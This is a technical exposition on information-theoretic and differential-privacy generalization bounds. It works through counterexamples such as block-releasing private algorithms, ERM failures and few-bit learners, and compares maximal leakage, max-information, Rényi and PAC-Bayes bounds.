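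Changing one example affects the output only if the algorithm releases that example's block, so the algorithm is (0, δ_DP)-differentially private. An algorithm that released the entire sample with probability 0.001 would be equally private but would overfit on only one run in a thousand. Using ten blocks makes overfitting ten times as common, because privacy limits the risk to each example separately, so the algorithm can release each block with the full probability δ_DP. The gap when it overfits is smaller, 0.1 instead of 1, and the expected gap is 0.001 in both cases. The earlier learner that releases 100 random examples with probability 0.01 has the same δ_DP and overfits with probability exactly 0.01.

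The sample size does not affect this probability, so if δ_DP is fixed, more data cannot reduce the guaranteed failure probability below order δ_DP/t.

The linear dependence on δ_DP is tight, but the sample size need not grow as 1/δ in practice, because useful private algorithms can make δ_DP very small with a relatively small increase in sample size. For the noisy answers described above, the required sample size grows with log(1/(tδ)) to the power 3/2. With t = 0.1, cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles it. The mutual-information bound in *Learners that Use Little Information* would require a hundred times as many examples for the same improvement.

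### Alabdulmohsin's bound for private algorithms

Alabdulmohsin gives another bound for private algorithms, as Corollary 1:

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ (5/(4t))·[e^(ε_DP) − 1 + δ_DP + √(2 log 9/(25m))].

He compares it with Lemma 7.4 and concludes that its dependence on δ_DP and t is tight up to a constant factor. For the ten blocks, the corollary gives 0.18, about 18 times the true probability. More than 90% of the 0.18 comes from the 1/√m term.

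The proof of the corollary bounds J in terms of the privacy parameters and then applies Theorem 4. The balanced function is a counterexample to Theorem 4, so the proof fails. It is not a counterexample to the corollary, because it is not private.

The bound on J in Alabdulmohsin's Proposition 4, (e^(ε_DP) − 1 + δ_DP)/2, is also too small by a factor of two. The block algorithm has ε_DP = 0 and an expected gap of δ_DP, so its J is at least δ_DP, but the proposition gives an upper bound of δ_DP/2. The error comes from applying the definition of privacy to one output at a time. δ_DP limits the change in the probability of any set of outputs, but it does not limit the sum of the changes over single outputs in the way the proof assumes. The swapping argument gives the correct bound, e^(ε_DP) − 1 + δ_DP.

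Alabdulmohsin is still right about the δ_DP/t dependence, because Theorem 7.2 and Lemma 7.4 establish it without using J. For t ≥ 18ε_DP and large m, they also show that an exponentially small term can replace the 1/√m term.

### Later proofs of the transfer theorem

Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, prove the transfer theorem without a monitor. They imagine redrawing the sample after the exchange from its conditional distribution given the record of questions and answers. The redrawn sample has the same joint distribution with the record as the original, so the answers must fit it equally well. But the answers were fixed before the redraw, so they must be close to the conditional averages of the questions.

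Privacy keeps those conditional averages close to the population averages. Jung and colleagues show that, for any c > 0, the two differ by more than e^(ε_DP) − 1 + 2c with probability at most δ_DP/c. This gives much better constants than the monitor. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, ε_DP can be about 0.025 instead of 0.0016. This assumes that δ_DP = 0.000075 and that the answers are within 0.025 of the sample averages except with probability 0.0001.

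Jung and colleagues suggest that their theorem might still be improved by replacing the factor δ_DP/c, which resembles Markov's inequality, with an exponential dependence like that in Chernoff bounds. The block algorithm rules this out for δ_DP. Its output determines the sample average of q, so the conditional average equals the sample average and differs from the population average by at least 0.1 with probability 0.00996. With 2c just below 0.1, their bound on this probability is 0.02, which is within about a factor of two of the best possible.

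Max-information, the whole-sample measure from the previous section, also gives a bound, but one that is much weaker in δ_DP. According to a result that Smith quotes, an (ε_DP, δ_DP)-private algorithm has approximate max-information of order ε_DP²m, except for a failure probability of order m√(δ_DP/ε_DP). For m = 200,000, ε_DP = 0.01 and δ_DP = 10⁻¹⁰, m√(δ_DP/ε_DP) equals 20, which guarantees nothing because a probability is at most 1. Theorem 7.2 gives 10⁻⁸ for a gap of 0.18. However, max-information also covers hypothesis tests, where the analyst does not ask for an average.

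### Pure privacy and finite alphabets

The block algorithm has ε_DP = 0, so all of its overfitting comes from δ_DP. A purely private algorithm, with δ_DP = 0, cannot overfit in this way. If it gives an output positive probability on one sample, it must also do so on every sample that differs in one example, and hence on every sample of the same size. The block algorithm fails this condition because almost no other sample contains the block of real numbers it outputs. Lemma 7.4 therefore does not rule out exponential decay under pure privacy.

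*On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the information that purely private algorithms reveal when each example takes one of K values and the algorithm ignores the order of the examples. Only the number of times each value occurs can then affect the output. There are at most (m+1)^(K−1) possible lists of counts, so the output reveals at most (K−1)·ln(m+1) nats, with or without privacy. For a hundred coin tosses this bound is 4.6 nats, while the average of the tosses reveals about 3.

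Under pure privacy, similar counts lead to similar outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the range of each count into s parts and choose one representative sample from each of the resulting cells. Their basic bound is the smallest value, over s from 1 to m, of

(K−1)·ε_DP·m/s + (K−1)·ln s − ln(1 + e^(−ε_DP·m)),

where the last term is present only if s ≥ 2. The term with m/s allows for the distance between a sample and its representative, and ln s for the number of representatives. With s close to ε_DP·m, the bound is about (K−1)(1 + ln(ε_DP·m)).

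The last term is the improvement over a 2021 bound by Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund. It can be tiny, for example about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ nats when m = 1,000 and ε_DP = 0.1. A refined version leaves out cells that no sample can reach and compares neighbouring cells, which improves the bound more noticeably.

Another version uses the fact that the counts almost always stay within about √(m ln m) of their expected values, so the representatives only have to cover that region. Writing R for 2√(m ln m), this bound is the smallest value, over s from 1 to R, of

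ε_DP·K·R/(2s) + min{K ln s, ln(K·s^(K−1))} − ln(1 + e^(−ε_DP(⌈R/s⌉+1))) + 2Kε_DP/m,

where the two middle terms are again present only if s ≥ 2.

A much simpler argument provides a useful comparison. Under pure privacy, changing one example changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ε_DP²/2. Adding this up over the examples gives I(S;H) ≤ mε_DP²/2, for any kind of data. With m = 1,000, K = 2 and ε_DP = 0.1, the bounds are:

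| Bound | Information (nats) | Resulting bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible counts, no privacy | 6.9 | 0.059 |
| Basic bound with representatives | 5.6 | 0.053 |
| Refined set of cells | 5.3 | 0.051 |
| Simple bound, mε_DP²/2 | 5.0 | 0.050 |
| Typical counts only | 4.2 | 0.046 |

At ε_DP = 0.01, the simple bound falls to 0.05 nats, while the best of the 2026 bounds is 1.7 nats. For this m and K, the new bounds are better only when ε_DP is above about 0.09. If ε_DP stays fixed, their advantage grows with m because they increase only logarithmically.

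Liu and colleagues also bound the probability of a large gap, using maximal leakage. This is the logarithm of the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability that any sample gives to that output. For a purely private algorithm with ε_DP between 1/m and 1, they show that the maximal leakage is at most

(K−1)·ln(e(mε_DP + 1)).

For losses in [0,1], the gap is at least t with probability at most 2exp(leakage − 2mt²). In the example above with t = 0.1, this bound is about 10⁻⁶. Most of the benefit comes from the small number of possible examples, since counting the possible lists gives a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁶ even without privacy.

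These bounds are useful only when K is small compared with m, but the block algorithm requires a large K so that a fresh example rarely matches a released one. If we replace the interval [0,1] with a million equally likely values and keep m = 1,000 and t = 0.1, the leakage bound for ε_DP = 0.1 is about 5.6 million nats, and it would have to be below 20 to guarantee anything about the gap.

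## Learnability: a learner that reveals a few bits and fails with probability 1/m

The learners that release training data fail with a probability chosen by their designer, and their mutual information is infinite when the examples are real-valued, so they cannot test Theorem 8, which bounds the probability of a gap above t by (I + 1)/(2mt² − 1). Testing it requires a learner that reveals only a few bits and still fails with probability close to the bound. Bassily and colleagues construct one for a classification problem. An older example, which Alabdulmohsin cites as an inspiration for Theorem 5, also has infinite mutual information, but the data determine when that learner fails.

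### PAC learning and Vapnik's general setting

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In this model, an unknown rule from a known class labels the examples. The learner has to return a hypothesis whose true error is at most t (approximately correct) with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample (probably), whatever distribution the examples come from. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, trace the model to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Valiant. For a class of VC dimension d, the smallest error that a learner can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

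d/m + (1/m)·log(1/δ).

The obvious learner returns any hypothesis in the class that makes no mistakes on the sample. Its standard guarantee is slightly worse, with (d/m)·log(m/d) as the first term. In both guarantees, δ appears only inside a logarithm.

Vapnik's general learning setting does not require labels. A learning problem consists of a set of hypotheses, a set of possible examples and any bounded function that gives the loss of each hypothesis on each example. Classification is one special case. Another is k-means clustering, where a hypothesis is a set of k centres and the loss is the squared distance from an example to the nearest centre. A problem is learnable if some learning rule has an average true error that converges to the lowest in the class, at a rate that holds for every distribution.

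Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means returning a hypothesis with the lowest training error. If a classification problem is learnable, ERM learns it, and the number of examples it needs grows only with log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) shows that neither statement holds in the general setting. In its Example 3, ERM works on average, but the number of examples it needs scales poorly as δ shrinks.

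### An example where ERM fails when the signs cancel

Each example in this problem is a triple (x, y, z). The point x comes from a continuous distribution on [0,1], while y and z are independent fair signs, +1 or −1. The class contains good and bad hypotheses:

- The good ones are the two constant functions, +1 and −1. Their loss on an example is y·h(x).
- The bad ones are 0 everywhere except on a finite, non-empty set of points, where they are all +1 or all −1. If there are k such points, the loss is z·h(x)/(2k) on each of them and 1 everywhere else.

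A constant has a true error of 0 because y is a fair sign. A bad hypothesis has a true error of 1, because a fresh x almost surely misses its finite set. (The losses in this example lie between −1 and 1.)

If the m values of y don't add up to zero, one of the constants has a total training loss of −1 or lower. No bad hypothesis can get below −½, so ERM returns a good one. If the values of y do add up to zero, both constants have a training loss of 0. A bad hypothesis that is nonzero on all m training points and has the right sign has a total loss of −|Σz|/(2m), which is negative unless the values of z also add up to zero. When it is negative, ERM returns such a hypothesis, whose true error is 1 above the best possible.

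The signs cancel with probability about 0.80/√m when m is even and never cancel when m is odd, so the example only works for even m. At m = 100 this probability is 8.0%, and ERM fails on at least 7.3% of samples. At m = 10,000 it still fails on about 0.8%. Since the excess error is either 0 or 1, its average equals the failure probability, and Markov's inequality is exact. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no bound on ERM's failure probability in this problem can fall exponentially in m.

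The problem itself is easy, since a rule that always returns +1 is optimal. ERM is also stable here in the weak sense that replacing an example changes the loss on that example by only about 1/√m on average. This kind of stability is equivalent to a small expected gap, so it does not prevent rare failures.

The two constants are the mirrored coin hypotheses from the section on the expected gap, and on ordinary samples ERM picks the one that the majority of the signs favours. This contributes 0.80/√m to the average size of the gap, and the rare failures contribute almost the same amount. J is about 1.2/√m, or 0.11 at m = 100. In Example 3, then, J and the failure probability are both of order 1/√m, which Alabdulmohsin calls typical for J. This rate follows from how often random signs cancel, whereas with the releasing learner it was a matter of choice.

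Alabdulmohsin writes that the proof of Theorem 5 combines techniques from Example 3 and from the private algorithm that releases blocks, but doesn't say which techniques came from which source. Judging by the constructions, the continuous distribution on [0,1] came from Example 3, as did the hypothesis that singles out a finite set of training points, which a fresh example almost never hits. The random release, which is independent of the data, matches the block algorithm.

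Example 2 in the same paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is an even closer match. Its hypotheses are finite subsets of [0,1], and the loss is 1 for examples in the subset and 0 for all others, as in Theorem 5. The learning rule returns its whole sample, unless two training examples coincide, when it returns the empty set. On a continuous distribution its training error is always 1 and its true error is always 0, so it is a releasing learner with t = 1 and q = 1 that reaches the lowest possible true error without generalizing at all. The rule still learns the problem on every distribution, because repeated examples make it return the empty set when there are few possible values, and the sample has little total probability when there are many.

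### A long list of half-correct hypotheses

For Proposition 11, Bassily and colleagues use a domain of N points, where N is even and very large. The distribution is uniform and every point has label 1, so the constant hypothesis 1 is correct everywhere. Before seeing any data, they fix a list of r subsets T₁, …, T_r, each containing half of the domain.

The learner looks for the first subset on the list that contains its entire sample. If it finds one, it returns the function that is 1 on that subset and 0 elsewhere. Otherwise, it returns the constant function 1. Its training error is zero in both cases, but its true error is ½ when it finds such a subset.

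A single subset contains all m examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. By Claim 12 of the paper, about 2ᵐ/m subsets can be chosen so that at least one of them contains the whole sample with probability between 1/m and 4/m.

To see why, we choose r = 2·2ᵐ/m random subsets, each containing half the domain. By the union bound, the failure probability is at most r·2⁻ᵐ = 2/m. For a lower bound, we subtract the probability that both subsets in a pair contain the sample, summed over all pairs. Two random halves share about a quarter of the domain, so this probability is about 4⁻ᵐ per pair if N is large. There are about r²/2 pairs, so we subtract about 2/m² in total. The failure probability is therefore between roughly 2/m − 2/m² and 2/m. The lower bound is an average over random lists, so at least one list does as well.

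Another way to build the list is explicit. Let the domain be all possible rows of r coin tosses, and let Tᵢ contain the rows in which the i-th toss is heads. The learner looks for a coin that landed heads in all m rows of its sample. This is the thousand-coin experiment, except that the number of coins grows with m and the learner returns a correct hypothesis if it finds no such coin. The coins are independent, so the failure probability is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)^r, which is 1.98% for m = 100.

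### Two bits on average, a hundred bits at a time

The sample determines the output, so I(S;H) is the entropy of H. If the learner fails with probability p, recording whether it failed takes h(p) bits on average, where h is the entropy of a coin with that probability of heads. Recording which subset it returned takes at most log₂ r bits, but only on a fraction p of the samples. Hence

I(S;H) ≤ h(p) + p·log₂ r.

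With p ≤ 4/m and r at most 2ᵐ, this is at most 1 + 4 = 5 bits, however large m is.

At m = 100 the list with r = 2·2ᵐ/m has about 2.5 × 10²⁸ subsets, and log₂ r is 94.4. The information is 0.14 + 1.87, or about 2.0 bits. The table compares Theorem 8 with the true failure probability over the range in Claim 12, for m = 100 and t just below ½:

| Failure probability | Information (bits) | Theorem 8 | Ratio |
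|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 4.1% | 4.1 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 6.1% | 3.1 |
| 4% | 4.1 | 10.3% | 2.6 |

The ratios hardly change for larger m, because the bound and the failure probability both fall as 1/m. For the middle row, the exact coin inequality of Issa and colleagues lowers the bound to 3.1%. Much of the remaining gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper bound of 4 × 10⁻²² on the probability that a hypothesis that is wrong half the time fits all 100 examples. The true probability is 8 × 10⁻³¹.

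The learner can fail with probability 1/m and still reveal only a few bits because mutual information is an average over samples. Finding a hypothesis that is wrong on half of the domain but right on all m examples requires searching through about 2ᵐ candidates, and identifying the one that works takes about m bits. For example, revealing a hundred bits on one sample in fifty adds only two bits to the average.

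*Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density* (2020) describes this kind of behaviour using the information density, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability given the sample to its overall probability. Its mean is I(S;H). For the learner in the middle row, the information density is 0.03 bits on 98% of samples and about 100 bits on the rest, so its standard deviation is 14 bits, seven times the mean. The paper's bounds improve with δ only to the extent that large values of the information density are rare.

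This learner's expected gap is far below the bound. It has size p/2, or 1% at m = 100, while the bound √(I/(2m)) is 8.3%. The majority learner comes close to this bound but not to the other one, so each bound needs its own example.

### Why VC theory still holds

For each m, the learner chooses from a finite class of r + 1 hypotheses, so VC theory applies. The union bound on the failure probability is 2/m, which is almost exactly the true value. The failure probability doesn't fall exponentially because the class grows with m.

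Suppose we keep the list for m = 100 but give the learner 200 examples. The chance that one of the 2.5 × 10²⁸ subsets contains the whole sample falls to about 1.6 × 10⁻³², consistent with the exponential decay that VC theory predicts. To keep failing 1% of the time, the learner needs a new list of about 1.6 × 10⁵⁸ subsets.

The VC dimension d grows with the list. In the coin version it is log₂ r rounded down, or 94 for the list that goes with 100 examples. Some growth is unavoidable, because the standard guarantee quoted above for a learner with zero training error allows a true error of ½ with probability 1/m only if d is at least proportional to m. A VC bound with a fixed d therefore excludes such learners, but a bound on I(S;H) does not, because I(S;H) can stay at two bits as the class grows.

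### The same failure rate with a class of VC dimension 1

These failures can still occur for a fixed class with a small VC dimension if the learner may return hypotheses from outside the class. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove this for the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. The algorithm considers every labeling of the sample and a test point, m + 1 points in total, that the class allows. It connects any two labelings that differ at only one point and gives each connection a direction in advance. If the sample leaves two possible labels for the test point, the direction of the connection between the two corresponding labelings decides the prediction.

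The average error of this algorithm is at most d/(m+1), so by Markov's inequality its error is at most d/((m+1)δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Warmuth conjectured that the algorithm always achieves the optimal rate for PAC learning, which is much better than this bound. Aden-Ali and colleagues refute the conjecture for a wide range of classes, including intervals on the line and half-planes. For any δ between about d/m and a constant, they show that some version of the algorithm has an error of at least order d/(mδ) with probability at least δ.

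The simplest case is the class of functions on the integers that equal 1 on at most one point, which has VC dimension 1. The examples are uniform on the numbers from 1 to 2m, and the true label is always 0. For simplicity, suppose the m training points are all different. Call a sample bad if the sum of its points leaves a fixed remainder a when divided by 2m + 1. If its sample is bad, the learner predicts 1 at every unseen point and 0 at the training points, so its true error is ½. Otherwise, it predicts 0 everywhere.

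Its average error is still small. If we remove one of any m + 1 points to serve as the test point, different choices leave sums with different remainders. At most one choice therefore leaves a bad sample, and the learner errs with probability at most 1/(m+1). But there are only 2m + 1 possible remainders, so if the bad samples are those with the most common remainder, they make up at least 1/(2m+1) of all samples. (Coding theorists call these sets of samples Varshamov–Tenengolts codes.) If we instead picked the directions of the connections at random, independently for each set of m + 1 points, the errors would spread thinly over many samples, and large errors would be much rarer.

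At m = 100, about one sample in 201 is bad, and on a bad sample the output reveals the whole sample. The entropy of the output is about 1 bit, so this learner is very similar to the one in Proposition 11. VC theory doesn't apply to this learner because the function that is 1 at every unseen point is not in the class.

### The dependence on I, t and δ together

Theorem 8 requires on the order of I/(t²δ) examples to guarantee a failure probability of at most δ. Proposition 11 shows that the factor 1/δ is necessary when t is ½ and I is a few bits. To show that the factor I/t² is necessary, Bassily and colleagues apply the earlier argument from VC theory to the class of all labelings of d points.

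For a direct example with the same class, suppose each example is drawn uniformly from d points and labeled by a fair coin toss. The learner assigns each point its most frequent label in the sample, so it is in effect d copies of the majority coin learner, each with about m/d tosses. It reveals at most d bits, and on almost every sample its gap is about 0.40·√(d/m). The gap stays above t until m reaches about 0.16·d/t². For d = 100 and t = 0.1, that is 1,600 examples, while Theorem 8 with δ = ½ requires 10,150.

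Taken separately, these examples don't show that the product I/(t²δ) is necessary, because both are consistent with a requirement of order I/t² + 1/δ. That sum can be far smaller than the product. With I = 10 bits, t = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the sum is 1,100 and the product is 100,000.

A small change to the coin version of Proposition 11 rules out the sum. The learner now looks for a coin that landed heads in at least a fraction ½ + t of the rows, rather than in all of them. If one exists, the learner returns it; otherwise, it returns the correct constant. A returned coin has true error ½ and training error at most ½ − t.

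For small t and large mt², a fair coin lands heads that often with probability of roughly exp(−2mt²). An overall failure probability of δ therefore takes about δ·exp(2mt²) coins. Identifying one of them takes about 2.89mt² bits, and the learner has to do so on a fraction δ of its samples. So I is about 2.89mt²δ, and

m ≈ I/(2.89t²δ).

This matches the leading term of Theorem 8, with the constant that its proof gives before rounding. For t = 0.1, the numbers are:

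| Examples | Number of coins | Information (bits) | Failure probability | Theorem 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 × 10⁸ | 3.4 | 10% | 23% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁸⁷ | 3.0 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | about 10⁸⁷⁴ | 2.9 | 0.1% | 0.20% |

Ten times as many examples reduce the failure probability only by a factor of ten, even though the information stays at about three bits. No bound that uses only I, t and m can reduce the requirement of I/(t²δ) examples by more than a constant factor.

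The modified learner is odd because it sometimes picks a coin with a training error of 40% over a hypothesis with zero training error. For learners that always reach zero training error, Bassily and colleagues' bound requires only about I/(tδ) examples. A construction using coins that land heads with probability 1 − t shows that this is also the right order. Each coin has a true error of t and lands heads in all m rows with probability (1 − t)ᵐ, or about e^(−mt) for small t. If the learner again looks for a coin with no tails, identifying it takes about 1.44mt bits, so m is about I/(1.44tδ).

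## Conditions that restore exponential decay

The learners that make the factor 1/δ necessary reveal very little information about the data on most samples and a great deal on a few. A bound that uses only the average information revealed must also hold for these learners. If a condition also limits how much is revealed on those few samples, the bound's dependence on the failure probability δ improves from 1/δ to log(1/δ).

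For a sample s and a hypothesis h, let ρ be the probability that the learner returns h on s, divided by the overall probability that it returns h. The logarithm of ρ is the information density, and I(S;H) is its average. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, start from a standard lemma about ρ. For any event E and any c > 0,

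P(E) ≤ c·Q(E) + P(ρ > c),

where Q(E) is the probability that E would have if S and H were independent. Outcomes with ρ ≤ c are at most c times as likely as under independence, and the second term covers all the others.

If E is a gap of at least t, Hoeffding's inequality bounds Q(E) by 2exp(−2mt²). Setting c = exp(mt²) then gives

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−mt²) + P(ln ρ > mt²).

For m = 1,000 and t = 0.1, the first term is only 0.00009, so the bound depends mainly on the probability that the output reveals more than 10 nats (ln ρ > 10). If we know only the average I, Markov's inequality bounds this probability by about (I + 0.37)/(mt²), which has the same order as the bound in Theorem 8 of *Learners that Use Little Information*. A bound on the k-th moment of ln ρ improves the rate to 1/mᵏ. Exponential decay requires large values of ln ρ to be exponentially rare or impossible.

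### Max-information and pure privacy

Max-information replaces the average of log₂ρ with its maximum. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, define it as the smallest b such that seeing the output never makes any sample more than 2ᵇ times as likely as before. The approximate version allows an additional probability β. With Hoeffding's inequality, this gives

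P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ 2ᵇ·2exp(−2mt²) + β.

Setting β = δ/2, the learner needs (b·ln 2 + ln(4/δ))/(2t²) examples, and δ appears only inside a logarithm.

The few-bit learner from the previous section fails on 2% of samples at m = 100. Its approximate max-information is at most 0.03 bits for β = 2%, but about 99 bits for β = 1%. Its mutual information, which is 2 bits, does not reflect this jump.

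The same inequality corrects significance tests that an analyst chose after looking at the data. To keep the chance of a false discovery to at most 5% when b = 3 bits and β = 1%, the analyst should reject a null hypothesis only if the p-value is at most (0.05 − 0.01)/2³ = 0.005.

Pure differential privacy limits max-information. According to a theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, a purely private algorithm has approximate max-information of at most

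ε_DP²m/2 + ε_DP·√(m·ln(2/β)/2) nats

when the examples are independent. Choosing β to balance the two terms of the probability bound gives

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ 4exp(−2ms²), where s = (√(16t² − 3ε_DP²) − ε_DP)/4.

For small ε_DP, s is close to t − ε_DP/4 and is positive whenever ε_DP < 2t. With t = 0.1 and ε_DP = 0.1, the bound is 8 × 10⁻⁴ at 1,000 examples and about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at 2,000. The bound also holds for real-valued data.

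Bounding the failure probability through mutual information loses the exponential decay. The simple bound for a purely private algorithm is I ≤ mε_DP²/2, which grows with m. Putting it into Theorem 8 gives a bound of 43% on the failure probability at 1,000 examples, and this never falls below 36% however large m is.

Approximate privacy (δ_DP > 0) does not give exponential decay, because the algorithm that releases blocks of its data fails with a probability set by δ_DP. Rogers and colleagues also show that order matters when an analyst combines algorithms. Running an algorithm with only a few possible outputs and then an approximately private one can reveal the entire dataset.

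### Maximal leakage

Max-information depends on the single most revealing outcome. Maximal leakage, the logarithm of Σ_h max_s P(H = h | S = s), is never larger and is often easier to compute. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, turn the bound 2exp(leakage − 2mt²) on the probability of a large gap into a sample size:

m ≥ (leakage + ln(2/δ))/(2t²), with leakage in nats.

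Issa and colleagues give a short proof of the underlying inequality. Suppose each fixed hypothesis has a large gap with probability at most q. By Bayes' rule, learning that the output was h raises any sample's probability by a factor of at most max_s P(h|s)/P(h), so the probability of a large gap given h is at most q times this factor. Averaging over outputs weights each of these bounds by P(h), which cancels the denominator and bounds the overall probability of a large gap by q·Σ_h max_s P(h|s).

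Because of this cancellation, a hypothesis that a deterministic learner returns on one sample in a billion counts as much as one it returns half the time. Leakage can therefore distinguish the two ten-bit learners from the section on probability bounds. For t = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the one with 1,024 equally likely outputs and the one that picks from 2⁹⁹² others on 1% of samples require:

| Learner | Leakage (bits) | Examples, leakage bound | Examples, Theorem 8 |
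|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 equally likely outputs | 10 | 612 | 55,050 |
| 2⁹⁹² rare outputs | 992 | 34,645 | 55,050 |

The union bound gives the 612. The average of 10,000 coin tosses has 10,001 possible values, so the leakage is at most 9.2 nats. The probability of a gap of 0.1 is then at most 3 × 10⁻⁸³, while Theorem 8 gives 4.4%.

The few-bit learner is deterministic and has about 2.5 × 10²⁸ possible outputs at m = 100, so its leakage is 94.4 bits, or 65.4 nats. For t = ½, the bound is 2exp(65.4 − 50), about ten million, which guarantees nothing. Any valid bound must be at least 2%, because the learner fails on 2% of samples. If we replace Hoeffding's inequality with the exact probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that a given subset contains the whole sample, the leakage bound is 2%. More data doesn't help, because the learner's list grows with m. Each additional example adds almost 0.69 nats of leakage but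 lowers the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality by only 0.5.

Esposito and colleagues show that exp(leakage) is the best possible factor for any given learner with finitely many samples and outputs, because some distribution of samples and some event attain it. That event need not be a large generalization gap. The dependence on δ is also right, because even a hypothesis fixed in advance can need on the order of log(1/δ)/t² examples.

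Adding noise reduces leakage. Suppose an algorithm publishes the average of m numbers in [0,1] with Laplace noise of scale 1/(m·ε_DP), which makes it purely ε_DP-differentially private. This privacy guarantee alone limits the leakage to m·ε_DP nats, which is 100 nats for m = 1,000 and ε_DP = 0.1. Calculating the leakage directly gives ln(1 + m·ε_DP/2), or about 3.9 nats for the same values.

Esposito and colleagues apply this to a learner that chooses from an infinite list of hypotheses. The learner adds exponential noise with mean i^1.1/m^(1/3) to the training error of the i-th hypothesis and returns the hypothesis with the lowest total. The leakage is at most 11·m^(1/3) nats. For t = 0.1, the resulting bound falls below 1 at about 13,000 examples and is below one in a million at 14,000. But the noise can make the learner return a hypothesis with a higher training error, so a small gap does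 not guarantee a low true error.

If an analyst runs a second algorithm that depends on the output of the first, the total leakage is at most the sum of the two worst-case leakages. But leakage, like mutual information, is infinite for a deterministic algorithm that copies one real-valued example.

### Between mutual information and maximal leakage

Rényi divergence of order α > 1 gives more weight to large density ratios than KL divergence does:

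D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1))·ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

Sibson's α-mutual information I_α is the smallest Rényi divergence of order α between the joint law of (S, H) and any law in which H is independent of S and S keeps its own distribution. It never decreases as α grows, and it approaches I(S;H) as α falls to 1 and maximal leakage as α goes to infinity.

Esposito and colleagues prove that

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(((α − 1)/α)·(I_α − 2mt²)),

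so (I_α + ln 2 + (α/(α − 1))·ln(1/δ))/(2t²) examples are enough. For a fixed α, the cost is again logarithmic in 1/δ. A smaller α makes the information term smaller but increases the multiplier on ln(1/δ), which is 2 at α = 2 and 101 at α = 1.01. As α approaches 1, the bound becomes trivial, so this family does not contain a bound for ordinary mutual information.

For a deterministic learner, I_α equals (α/(α − 1))·log Σ_h P(h)^(1/α). The few-bit learner at m = 100 has the following values:

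| Order α | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 (mutual information) | 2.0 |
| 1.01 | 2.9 |
| 1.1 | 39 |
| 2 | 89 |
| ∞ (maximal leakage) | 94 |

For any fixed α above 1, however close, I_α grows by almost one bit per example, while the mutual information stays at about two bits. A limit on I_α therefore excludes this learner once m is large. At m = 100 and t = ½, no choice of α brings the bound below about 21%, compared with 6.1% for Theorem 8. Esposito and colleagues leave the best trade-off between the two terms as an open problem.

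### Measuring the divergence for the sample at hand

PAC-Bayes bounds use D_S, the KL divergence between the learner's output distribution on the actual sample and a reference distribution. Maurer's version in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) bounds the gap, averaged over the learner's own randomness, by

√((D_S + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. If D_S is at most ten bits on every sample, a gap of at most 0.1 requires 778 examples for δ = 1% and 897 for δ = 0.1%.

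If D_S varies, the bound on the gap varies with it. Chu and Raginsky, in *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, also treat a single output. For losses in [0,1], their argument gives

|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≤ √(1.5·(ln(1 + ρ) + ln(2/δ))/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ρ now compares the probability of the output on this sample with its probability under the reference distribution.

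For the few-bit learner, suppose the reference distribution gives probability ½ to the correct constant hypothesis and spreads the rest evenly over the list of subsets. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1%, the bound on the gap is 0.36 when the learner returns the constant. When it returns a subset, the bound is 1.05, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. δ can be far smaller than the learner's 2% failure probability because the bound is vacuous on exactly the samples where the learner fails. The user can see which bound applies, but has no guarantee in advance that it will be the smaller one.

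Ligett and Shenfeld (2020), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, limit rare leaks about single examples in a similar way. They define the stability loss of an output as the total variation distance between a randomly picked training example's original distribution and its distribution given that output. J is the average stability loss. Their condition also limits the probability of outputs with a large stability loss.

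To see why this helps, suppose that the output includes the training error. Given the output, the average loss of a random training example is then exactly the training error, so the gap is at most the stability loss. Hence

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ P(stability loss ≥ t).

Including the training error is essential because the balanced function alone has zero stability loss. For the learner that releases part of its sample, the two probabilities are equal.

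Ligett and Shenfeld study algorithms that answer questions about averages with answers that are accurate on the sample. They prove that their condition is sufficient and necessary for these algorithms to generalize when each question may depend on earlier answers, although necessity requires one additional question.

### The 2026 change-of-measure inequalities

A change-of-measure inequality bounds the probability of an event under one distribution in terms of its probability under another and a divergence between the two. Liu, Fan and Gündüz derive a family of these inequalities by reducing each problem to two biased coins, a reduction also used in the proof of Lemma 9 of *Learners that Use Little Information*.

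Their first result sharpens the lemma from the start of this section:

P(E) ≤ c·Q(E) + E[max(0, 1 − c/ρ)].

The old lemma gives full weight to every outcome with ρ > c, whereas the new one gives an outcome with ρ = 2c a weight of only 1/2. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma on optimal tests, the new bound with the best c is the tightest possible given only Q(E) and the distribution of ρ, provided that events may involve an extra random draw.

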